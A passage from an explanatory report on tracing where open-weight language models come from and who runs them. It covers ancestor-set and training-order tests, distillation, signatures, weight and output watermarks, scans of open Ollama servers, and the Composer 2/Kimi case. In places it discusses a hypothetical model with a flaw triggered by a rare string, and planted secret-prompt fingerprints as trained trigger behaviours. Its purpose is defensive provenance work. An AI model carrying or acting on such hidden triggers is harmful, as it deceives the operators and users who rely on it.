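If Quill runs a fine-tune of Clinic-Letters, which is itself a fine-tune of Marram, a test that names only the closest model will probably miss Marram. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of possible ancestors instead. The set can hold several models or none, and the aim is to make it as small as possible while meeting this condition:

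P(the set contains every true ancestor among the candidates) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 0.05, the set should miss an ancestor in at most 5% of cases.

The method starts with a list of candidate models and measures how far each one's answers are from the suspect's. It then tests whether the closest candidate stands out from the others, with the unrelated candidates serving as controls. The test shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, 1,000 times, and counts how often a candidate stands out as much in the shuffled data. If that happens in at most 5% of shuffles, the method adds the closest candidate to its set of matches and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

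Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models from Hugging Face with up to about three billion weights. When 50 candidates included a parent and a grandparent, the set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. An investigator could follow up on a set that small by asking operators or requesting weights.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than this result. The proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, so they must all be equally close to it. But the paper's measurements show that grandparents are less similar to the suspect than parents are. The proof therefore doesn't cover a typical chain from Marram through Clinic-Letters to Quill, and the 96% is an experimental finding.

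The guarantee also applies only as the number of prompts becomes very large. The default was 100,000, although results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000, depending on the case. Generating the prompts cost the researchers about $22. Sending them all to a commercial service could cost far more and might exceed its usage limits.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the first p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", with a high value supporting a company's claim that it copied nobody. This overstates what a high p-value shows. It means that no candidate stood out, which can also happen because the true parent isn't on the list or the test is too weak to detect it.

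### Traces of the training order

A model's developer knows the order in which the model saw its training text, which outsiders usually don't. Models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text from late in training than to text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this tendency as a fingerprint in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

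Marram's developer would take a random sample of training passages, find out how probable the suspect rates each one, and calculate:

score = rank correlation between log(P_suspect ÷ P_reference) and position in training

The reference is an unrelated model, and dividing by its probability corrects for some passages being easier to predict than others. If Marram's developer shuffled the text before training, as is common, a model trained independently would follow that order only by chance, so the p-value is exact whatever text the two models share.

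The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but detectable in large samples. The researchers tested over 40 fine-tunes of two families of research models, Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. They also found what appears to be a labelling error in Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used model. It is described as trained on text with the duplicates removed, but its probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value around 10⁻⁶⁰.

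Many services return text but no probabilities. In that case, the tester can give the suspect model the start of a training passage and check whether the next token it produces matches the original. With one query for each of three million passages, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. The team estimated that a typical test using probabilities would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

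Sometimes a tracker has only published text, such as posts from a social media account, and can't question the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues had some success in this case by repeating the last part of a model's training with the data in a different order and checking which version best predicted the text. With OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. In experiments with much smaller models, however, the signal faded after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

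An independent laboratory can't run any of these tests unless the developer discloses the training text and its order. Many developers avoid doing so for legal or competitive reasons. The researchers propose disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. That would let others check a developer's accusation without seeing the whole training set.

### What confuses the tests

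Prompt formatting can affect how much two models' answers agree more than shared descent does. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the simple agreement score from Nikolić and colleagues' test, used without its control models, was higher for a related pair than for an unrelated one. Guessing would give 50%. The related pair scored higher 98.8% of the time when every model received plain text, but 55.6% of the time when the chat models received their usual chat formatting and the others didn't. Stemma scored about 97% in both settings. Anyone comparing single words should therefore query Marram and the controls through the same kind of chat interface that Quill uses.

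Stemma also worked well with ordinary system prompts. The researchers ran seven chat models with 11 changes of set-up, including a prompt to imitate Stephen Hawking, instructions to reason step by step, and passages added from a document search. Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Those changes of set-up didn't include routing, in which a service sends, for example, easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Suppose 30% of the test prompts reach a Marram derivative that agrees with Marram 58% of the time, and the rest reach an unrelated model that agrees 35% of the time. Overall agreement is then 0.3 × 58% + 0.7 × 35%, or about 42%, which may be no higher than for the controls. If Quill routes by subject, unfinished sentences about surgeons might never reach the model that writes clinic letters. Prompts should therefore resemble the service's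 real work, and the tester should analyse different kinds of prompts separately and repeat the test on another day.

Shared training data can produce a false match. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test from Nikolić and colleagues to two Pythia models that the same organisation had trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed with each other on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with a real fine-tune of itself on 77.1%. The test gave a p-value of about 0.00001, which would have supported a false accusation. This was a particularly hard case because the prompts came from text that the models had probably seen in training, but rival companies also train on much of the same public text.

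Heavy fine-tuning, by contrast, hides real descent. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make a base model slightly prefer one of two random words, then checked whether suspect models had the same preferences. They tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised models and reported high detection rates with almost no false positives. The derivatives they missed had usually become much worse at general tasks. In the training-order study, the three fine-tunes with the weakest evidence of descent had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

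The derivatives that these tests miss may include useful products, even if the fine-tuning that hid their origin also made them worse at general exams. A program that writes only clinic letters could do badly on such exams and still sell well.

Most of these tests also assume that the operator isn't trying to defeat them, a limit that Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both state. If Quill's operator has a reason to hide the model's origin, a negative result is weak evidence about where the model came from.

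### Descent or imitation

Suppose Quill's maker distilled Marram by training a new model, from random weights, on a million of Marram's answers. The new model may choose the same next words and make the same mistakes because it learned them from Marram. A black-box test measures only how similar the answers are, so a match could come from either copied weights or imitation, and sending more prompts won't show which.

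| Origin of Quill's model | Comparing weights with Marram's | Comparing answers with Marram's |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of Marram | Match | Usually a match |
| Random start, trained on Marram's answers | No match | Could go either way |
| Fine-tune of Qwen on Marram's answers | No match, but a match with Qwen | Could go either way |
| Random start, trained on much the same public text | No match | Occasionally a false match |

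The published accuracy figures don't show how often imitation causes a match. Zhang and colleagues included six distilled models, but classed each as a relative of the model whose weights it started from. For example, they placed a Mistral model trained on text from a DeepSeek model in the Mistral family. They didn't test whether the distilled models also matched their teachers. Qiu and colleagues likewise treated distillation as a type of fine-tuning.

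The training-order test doesn't remove the ambiguity either. It tests whether the suspect is independent of Marram's training, and a model trained on Marram's answers is not independent of it. If some trace of the order passed through those answers, a very low p-value would be correct but wouldn't prove that anyone copied weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, so it remains unknown how much of the trace survives distillation.

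Marram's developer may not need to establish whether Quill's model descends from Marram to decide whether the clinic needs the flaw warning. With the operator's permission, the developer can send Quill a document containing the trigger string and a harmless instruction, and see whether Quill follows it. If it does, the clinic needs the warning however Quill acquired the flaw. If it doesn't, the operator should still check the origin of the model that writes the clinic's letters, because Quill may have sent the test document to a different one.

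An accusation of copying needs stronger evidence. Quill's maker could let a neutral laboratory compare the weights in confidence and check the training records for Marram's answers.

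## Marking a model before release

The tests in the last two sections rely on traits that a model has anyway. A developer can make tracking easier before release by signing the files, hiding a pattern in the weights, planting replies to secret prompts, or training the model to leave a statistical trace in its writing. These steps can help show which models descend from Marram, which products run it, and sometimes where its output ends up, but they can't show how many copies exist.

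### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that nobody can practically forge. The usual one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size, such as Marram's 128 billion bits of weights, into a 256-bit number. The chance that a different file has the same hash is about one in 10⁷⁷, so matching hashes show that two files are identical. But changing any one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, in a way that looks random, so hashes can't show that two files are nearly identical. A company can therefore search its disks for exact copies of Marram, but the search will miss a copy with even one altered weight.

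A hash doesn't show who made a file. If attackers replace Marram on a mirror, they can also replace the hash printed beside it. They can't forge the developer's digital signature, because only the developer's private key can produce it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*:

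1. The developer's program computes a hash for each of the model's files, including the weights, settings and vocabulary.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself stays the same.
3. The user's program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

A valid signature proves that the files are what the signer released, not that they are safe. The original Marram would pass the check despite its flaw. Signing would still help with the repair. Attackers could circulate a malicious "corrected Marram", but users could reject any version the developer hadn't signed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the files before publication.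 It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model.

CoSAI also lists intellectual property protection among the benefits. A signature mainly stops people from passing off their own model as Marram, so Tern's uploader could still discard Marram's signature and sign the weights as Tern. But the weight tests can show that the two models are related, and an independent record that the developer signed Marram four months before Tern appeared would be evidence that Marram came first.

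Every derivative needs a new signature, which gives its maker a chance to record its lineage. CoSAI proposes signed provenance claims, in which an identified person states what inputs and process they used to make a model. The maker of Clinic-Letters could list Marram's hash as an input. This would be more precise than Hugging Face's base-model field, because a hash identifies one exact version. The maker could still lie or leave Marram out. The standard's software did not yet support these claims when CoSAI approved its paper in September 2025.

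Adoption has started with the large platforms. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the standard. The figures for Hugging Face are old and concern a different kind of signature, used for individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own check.

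### A secret pattern in the weights

Unlike a hash, a pattern spread over millions of weights can survive changes to some of them. GaussMark adds a small random number to each weight in one grid of the model, and the developer keeps the list of numbers secret. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested GaussMark along with other methods.

GaussMark's own detector looks for the pattern in text, but a developer who has the suspect's weights could look for it there directly. Let ε be the list of random numbers, σ their standard deviation, and D the suspect's weights minus the unmarked original's. Then:

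z = (ε · D) ÷ (σ‖D‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results, and ‖D‖ is the overall size of D. If the suspect's maker never had the marked weights, z behaves like a draw from the standard bell curve and is almost never above 5. The grid that Gloaguen and colleagues marked in Llama 2 7B has about 45 million weights. Even if later training had changed each weight by 100 times the size of the mark, in directions unrelated to the pattern, z would be about 67.

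Marking adds little to most tracking, because comparing two models' weights already shows whether one descends from the other. It is more useful for tracing leaks. If each approved researcher's copy of Meta's first Llama model had carried a different pattern, Meta could have tested the leaked file for each one. The pattern depends on the position of each weight, so if somebody has reordered the neurons, the tester may first have to match them to the originals.

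### Replies to secret prompts

A developer can check for a planted fingerprint without access to the suspect model's weights. Before release, Marram's developer invents ten strings of characters that nobody would type by accident and picks a reply to each at random from a list of 1,000 words. The developer then fine-tunes Marram to give those replies while answering everything else as before. To check Quill, the developer sends it the ten strings and counts how many replies match.

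An unrelated model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of giving the right reply to any one string, so the chance of three or more right replies out of ten is at most about one in eight million. The developer can deposit a hash of the list with a third party before release and reveal the list in a dispute, to show that nobody chose the strings afterwards to fit Quill.

This method could also help distinguish copied weights from imitation. A model distilled from Marram's ordinary answers should not learn the secret replies if its training data did not include the secret strings, so a match is much better evidence of copied weights than general similarity.

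Like Marram's flaw, a planted fingerprint is a trained behaviour that a rare string triggers. The fingerprint is harmless, but a security researcher who finds one can't easily tell. Each check also reveals some of the strings to the operator, so the developer needs a supply of them. A negative result proves little, because fine-tuning can overwrite the replies, a merge can dilute them, and Quill may send odd-looking requests to another model. The developer should quantise, fine-tune and merge test copies before release and keep only the strings that still work.

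### Watermarks in the output

Sometimes a tracker has to identify a model from only a text or a picture it made. Companies that run their own models can watermark text by slightly changing how the program that runs the model picks each word. Users of an open-weight model control that program and can turn this step off, so the weights themselves have to produce the watermark.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. Their main method starts from a "red–green" watermark. Applied to Marram, it would work like this:

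1. A secret key and the previous token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" for the next token. After "kind", the green quarter might include "regards" but not "wishes".
2. The developer keeps an unmarked copy of Marram. At each point in the training text, a program takes this copy's probabilities for the next token and raises the green ones, making a green token about ten times as likely relative to the others.
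3. The developer trains a second copy to produce the raised probabilities by itself.
4. Before each adjustment, the program temporarily blends the second copy with the unmarked one. It then adjusts the second copy so that the blend gets closer to the raised probabilities.

The blend is:

blend = α × copy in training + (1 − α) × unmarked copy

The program draws α at random between 0.1 and 1 each time, so the watermark has to work even when the marked model makes up only a tenth of the mixture. Steps 1 to 3 are an older method called watermark distillation, and step 4 is new. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the older method took about four hours on four graphics processors, and the new method took about six hours on eight.

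Anyone with the key can check a text without running the model, by counting the green tokens. In a text of T tokens with G green ones:

z = (G − 0.25T) ÷ √(0.1875T)

A 200-token text from an unmarked source should have about 50 green tokens. If a text of that length has 90, z is 6.5, and about three unmarked texts in 100 billion would score that high. If it has 60, z is 1.6, and about one unmarked text in 20 would score that high.

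A match is evidence that the text came from Marram's family, but it doesn't show who ran the model or prove that anyone copied weights. One version of watermark distillation trains a model only on text from a watermarked model, and the new model learns the watermark from that text. A model distilled from Marram could learn Marram's watermark in the same way, even if the person training it didn't intend that.

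Developers of image generators have a similar choice. They can supply a separate program that marks each finished picture, but a user who runs the generator at home can leave that program out. Or they can train the generator's decoder, the part that turns its internal representation into pixels, to leave a faint pattern in every picture. Adapters usually change other parts of the generator, so a mark in the decoder has a good chance of surviving them. That matters because most of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found were adapters. Replacing the decoder removes the mark.

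The UK AI Security Institute accepts that people can remove output watermarks, but considers them valuable for studying how AI-generated content spreads, including content from open-weight models.

### Which marks survive

Gloaguen and colleagues put several text watermarks into Llama 2 7B, changed the model in common ways and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. They set the detector so that 5% of unmarked passages would count as marked. These are the shares of marked passages it found:

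| Change to the marked model | Red–green, by distillation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Long fine-tuning on mathematics, adapter only | 99% | 96% |
| Long fine-tuning on mathematics, all weights | 55% | 66% |
| Short fine-tuning on general web text, all weights | 35% | 48% |
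| Long fine-tuning on general web text, all weights | 22% | 29% |

Short fine-tuning ran for 500 training steps and long fine-tuning for 2,500. With only 100 passages per version, a result near 50% could be off by ten percentage points.

Quantisation hardly affects the watermark. Fine-tuning weakens it most, especially on text about the subject of the new training data. The mathematics rows look good partly because the test passages were ordinary prose, and the watermark was much weaker on mathematical text.

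The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which shows how poorly another model predicts a text. Lower is better, although repetitive text can also score low. Before any changes, the red–green model scored 6.6 and GaussMark 7.5. A variant designed to last longer raised detection after the half-and-half merge from 50% to 59%, but its perplexity was 9.1, which is too large a loss of quality for that gain.

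Training a watermark for longer can help it survive later fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermark into a small GPT-2 model on about nine billion tokens instead of 40 million, over 200 times as much text. The longer training raised detection from 66% to 91% after long fine-tuning on mathematics, and from 73% to 84% after long fine-tuning on web text. Nobody knows whether the gain would be similar in a large model.

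Scharff and colleagues' blending step is the better defence against merging. They used a stricter detector, with a 1% false positive rate. After merging with SLERP, a common method, their watermark's detection rate averaged 25 percentage points above that of ordinary watermark distillation, and the gap reached 51 points. When they merged a German fine-tune with a mathematics fine-tune, the watermark was easier to detect in the merged model than in either parent. Perhaps each round of fine-tuning had damaged the watermark differently, and averaging cancelled some of the damage.

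Before merging, the two methods produced text of similar quality and detected 98.0% and 98.7% of English passages. Making the watermark more durable against merging therefore had almost no effect on quality or detection, though both models were watermarked, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of watermarking itself. Fine-tuning is still the main weakness. It cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

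A developer can test a watermark with little compute before release by merging the marked model with the unmarked original. In 93% of the settings that Scharff and colleagues compared, this was a harsher test than a realistic series of merges with the same share of marked weights. It is weak evidence of whether the watermark survives fine-tuning, which needs its own test.

These detection rates are all for single short passages, so they understate what a tracker can detect when a service will generate as much text as the tracker requests. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced the share of green tokens in Quill's letters to 28%, compared with 25% by chance. One 200-token letter gives a z of about 1, which is too low to be useful evidence, but 100 letters give 9.8. The tracker should also count green tokens in similar letters from unmarked models, because clinic letters repeat stock phrases that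 may happen to be green, and collecting more letters doesn't remove that bias. An output watermark too weak to trace one social media post may therefore still identify the model behind a product.

### The EU's marking code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that software can recognise their output as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code on how to comply, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have approved it as adequate.

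The final code requires very little of a developer who publishes only weights. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories with generative systems to mark most content twice, with signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text longer than 200 tokens needs only the watermark. Signatories who also provide models are "encouraged" to build watermarks into them and to supply detectors before release, but the code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft went further, suggesting that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training.

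In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains that an open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50, but that the article doesn't apply to an open-source model that isn't itself a system. Article 50 therefore wouldn't apply to Marram's weights alone, though it probably would if the developer published them with a ready-to-use chat program. If Quill's operator offers its service in the EU, the operator generally has to mark the letters. It may use a watermark built into Marram, but remains responsible for whether the watermark works.

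The code also requires signatories to forbid users to remove metadata marks, but under a free and open-source licence a notice in the documentation is enough. A developer who provides only a model may sign voluntarily, and the commitments then apply to that model. The European Commission says that 103 organisations had signed the providers' section by 18 November, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators. Most of the code's commitments concern systems, so a company that has signed may not have watermarked its open weights.

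The code is also limited as a way to track models, because marks must show that content is AI-generated, but naming the underlying model and its version is optional. A compliant letter from Quill could carry two valid marks without showing that Marram wrote it.

### Choosing a mark

Signing is cheap and doesn't affect the model, so every developer can do it. The other marks take training time or alter the weights, and are worth adding only for a particular purpose:

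| Purpose | Mark | What a match proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find exact copies under any name | Hash | The file is identical to the original | Any change to the file breaks the match, including quantisation |
| Check that a download is genuine | Signature | The holder of the key signed exactly these files | People can share copies without it, and a thief can misuse a stolen key |
| Record lineage | Signed provenance claim | A known person declared this parent | The declaration may be false or missing |
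| Find out who leaked a restricted model | A different weight pattern in each copy | The weights descend from that person's copy | Reordering or heavy alteration can hide the pattern |
| Identify the model behind a service | Planted replies to secret prompts | The service very probably runs the model or a derivative | Fine-tuning and merging can erase the replies, and routing can bypass the model |
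| Trace text or images to a model family | Output watermark | The content probably came from the marked family, or from a model trained on its output | Short texts, editing and fine-tuning weaken it, as does merging unless training prepared for it |

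## Finding the products and servers that run a model

The tests and marks described so far help once a tracker has something suspicious to test, such as Tern's weights or Quill's answers. Marram's developer also needs to find the servers and products that nobody suspects yet, which download counts can't locate.

### Scanning for open servers

Ollama, the program for running models on a personal computer, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and it asks for no password. A scan finds these open servers in three steps:

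1. A program tries to connect to every internet address on port 11434, the numbered channel that Ollama uses by default.
2. If Ollama answers, the program asks for its list of models.
3. The program stores the reply, which gives each model's name, family, size and quantisation, along with the address and the date.

Ollama's list also has a hash for each packaged model, so a copy that somebody has only renamed would still match the original.

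The largest of these scans is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys. Over 293 days it recorded 175,108 servers in 130 countries. 36% of the servers appeared only once, while about 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of sightings. If the scan identified servers by internet address, a home computer whose address changes would count several times, so the number of machines could be well below 175,108.

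The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted servers, sightings or days. Llama's lead may be exaggerated, because Ollama's family label describes a model's layout, and other developers' models, including Mistral 7B, share Llama's layout. About 72% of the copies used 4-bit weights and 19% used 16-bit ones, so Marram's developer should release a 4-bit version of the corrected model on the same day as the full one.

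In the newest scan, on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, with signs of outside interference on 4,209 (54.8%) of them (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). On 1,817 servers, it found models that had come from a bare numerical address. Anyone who can reach an open server can load, copy or create models on it, and these appear in the same list as the owner's. If Marram is on a server's list, someone other than the owner may have put it there.

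Published counts differ enormously. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) repeated a search that Cisco's security researchers had made on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and got over 20 times as many results seven months later. Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives another figure, and Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports one from a VPN company that covers more than Ollama:

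| Scan | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, September 2025 | Ollama servers listed on Shodan | 1,139 |
| Insecure Stack, April 2026 | The same search | Over 25,000 |
| Censys, undated | Ollama servers on any port | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS, over 293 days | Ollama servers seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Mysterium VPN, September 2026 | Open AI servers of several kinds | 36,769 |
| Rapid7, November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

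Some of the difference comes from counting over ten months instead of on one day. Some also comes from which ports were scanned. Censys found over a quarter of its servers on a port other than the default, where a simple scan would miss them. Insecure Stack attributes part of the jump between the first two rows, but not all of it, to better indexing by Shodan. Even the ranking of countries depends on the scan. Germany came third in April, with 3,550 servers, and first in November, with 1,306. The table therefore can't show whether the number of open servers is rising. Repeated scans by one company are better evidence. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that rise over nine months for AI tools in general.

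Some servers that appear to run a model are decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and two similar programs. In four weeks, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for inventory, such as model lists and software versions, so many people are evidently making their own lists of which servers run which models. Fourteen decoys would hardly change a count of thousands of servers, though other security firms may run many more.

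A scan finds only servers whose owners left them open, which is its biggest gap. It misses any machine behind a firewall, presumably including most of those in banks and hospitals. Over half of the servers that SentinelLABS found were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which also serve homes. A model's share of open servers is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share of all servers.

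Finding a server is also easier than finding its owner. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network type for up to 19% of its data and calls nearly a fifth of the infrastructure anonymous. The share of owners who are hard to identify is probably higher, because an address on a home network usually leads only to the internet provider. Marram's developer could leave a message by creating a model on the server with the warning as its name, but doing that, or sending the server a document with the trigger string, would be tampering with someone else's machine. Asking internet providers or a national security agency to pass on the warning is slower but much safer.

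### What hosting companies can count

A company that runs models for paying customers has to measure their use to bill them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such companies, publishes some of its data. Its log for each request includes the time, the model, the company that ran it and the number of tokens (*State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text. They took each customer's location from the billing details, so a multinational that pays from one office appears in one country.

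The newest figures come from OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of the tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending because they cost more per token, so whether open models dominate depends on whether usage is measured in tokens or money.

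Token counts are also higher for models that agents use. Agents are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, and they usually send their earlier work back with each call. In October, the average agent request had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for an ordinary request. In November, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the requests. A model that a few thousand programmers use for agents can therefore rank above one with far more users. To plan a warning, Marram's developer should ask a host how many accounts use the model instead of relying on token counts.

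A usage table lists each model under the name its seller chose. In September 2026, a model called Space Bunny Alpha reached third place on OpenRouter in less than a week, with almost 14 trillion tokens, according to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026). Its developer was anonymous. Some testers suspected the Chinese company MiniMax, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this. If Space Bunny were a fine-tune of Marram, the usage table would not show it. An unidentified model with that much usage could also noticeably change the figures for each country. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models processed at least 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026).

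OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines. It can write to every account that has called Marram, so it is one of the quickest ways to deliver a warning. But if Quill's operator has one of those accounts, OpenRouter cannot know about the clinic behind that account.

### The model under Composer 2

On 19 March 2026, Anysphere, the company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. Its marketing referred to a base model but didn't say which one. The next day, a developer known as Fynn was testing the interface through which other programs can use Cursor and looked at the raw reply. As Sharma (2026) recounts in *Cursor Shipped Composer 2. One API Call Told the Real Story*, the reply contained the internal name of the model that had produced it:

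accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The letters "rl" are the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and "0317" is probably a date. Fynn posted the name with the comment "at least rename the model ID", and the post got 444,000 views in a day.

Somebody could have left an old name in place by mistake. But BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot's staff also tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. A matching tokenizer is weak evidence by itself, since a developer can reuse a tokenizer without the weights. Together the two clues made a strong case, and Cursor soon confirmed the connection to Kimi.

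According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base. This may explain why Composer 2 behaves differently from Kimi, but Composer 2 is still derived from it. Moonshot said that Cursor was authorised to use Kimi through a partnership arranged by the hosting company Fireworks AI. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a Cursor co-founder acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about provenance in future.

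Anyone can try the same thing on another product by installing it, routing its internet traffic through a program that records it, and searching the recording for model names. If the product runs its model on the user's device, an inspector can unpack the app and look for weight files, a config.json or a licence notice. For products with public code, a text search like the one Nguyen and colleagues ran on GitHub may be enough.

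Inspecting traffic works only if the operator exposes the model's name. Anysphere could have renamed the model, as Fynn suggested, and the reply would have shown nothing unusual. Someone could still have run the black-box tests, but they would have needed a reason to. Anysphere's next model, Composer 2.5, has the same Kimi base and runs only inside Cursor, with no public API and no copy on Hugging Face, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. A family tree built from Hugging Face's records would omit it.

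### Papers, tenders and incident reports

Scientific papers are a good source on research use because scientists normally name the models they ran. A tracker searches the full texts for "Marram-8B", then reads a random sample to see how many papers ran the model, since many mention it only to quote its test scores. If 600 papers name Marram and 40 out of 100 in the sample ran it, about 240 papers used it. Most papers give an email address, so these users are easy to warn. But researchers are a small and unusual group of users, and a paper may appear a year after the work.

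Public bodies often have to publish tenders for what they want to buy, and a tracker can search these for model names. The US House committees discussed below examined Chinese military records. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a July tender for a cyber training facility required bidders to integrate DeepSeek, and that another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. No internet scan could find that second system. However, a buyer may never have installed what its tender requested. A hospital would also be more likely to request "letter-writing software" than to name Marram, and private companies seldom publish tenders.

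Reports of cyberattacks and accidents can reveal users who would never answer a tracker's written questions. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, said the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To use such reports, a tracker has to collect them, check how each investigator identified the model, and count several articles about one attack as one incident. The resulting count can't show how common misuse is, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed, traced to a model and made public.

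### What two House committees learned by asking

The most direct method is to ask companies, since they can search their own systems. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party did this in 2026 and published the results on 20 November in a report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which has a separate classified annex.

The inquiry started in April with letters to Anysphere and the rental platform Airbnb, and the committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three were already known to use Chinese models. Fynn had exposed the Chinese model behind Anysphere's Composer 2. The House Homeland Security Committee's letter to Airbnb (2026) cites the company's public statement that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash got its letter after a founder wrote on X about giving lower-level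 work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

The letter to DoorDash shows how much such a request has to cover. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026), the letter asked for seven categories of records by 14 August, and for the staff responsible for AI infrastructure, security, procurement and legal review to attend a briefing a week later. The first category covered every model from a Chinese or Chinese-controlled developer that DoorDash or a subsidiary had evaluated or used, even in testing, since 1 January 2025. House committees can issue subpoenas, so a company has good reason to answer a letter.

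All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also held classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and met agencies, industry representatives and academics behind closed doors. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and IANS give the main results for each company:

| Company | What it runs | Details in the report |
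|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models for customer support, on servers in the United States | An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs | Engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and replacing one embedded model could take up to six months |
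| Anysphere | Composer 2, built on a Moonshot model | The base became public only because an independent developer identified it |

No outside method in this section could have produced the Airbnb figures, which give the task, the daily volume and the location of the servers. The Anysphere entry adds much less because it relies on the company's technical paper and press coverage.

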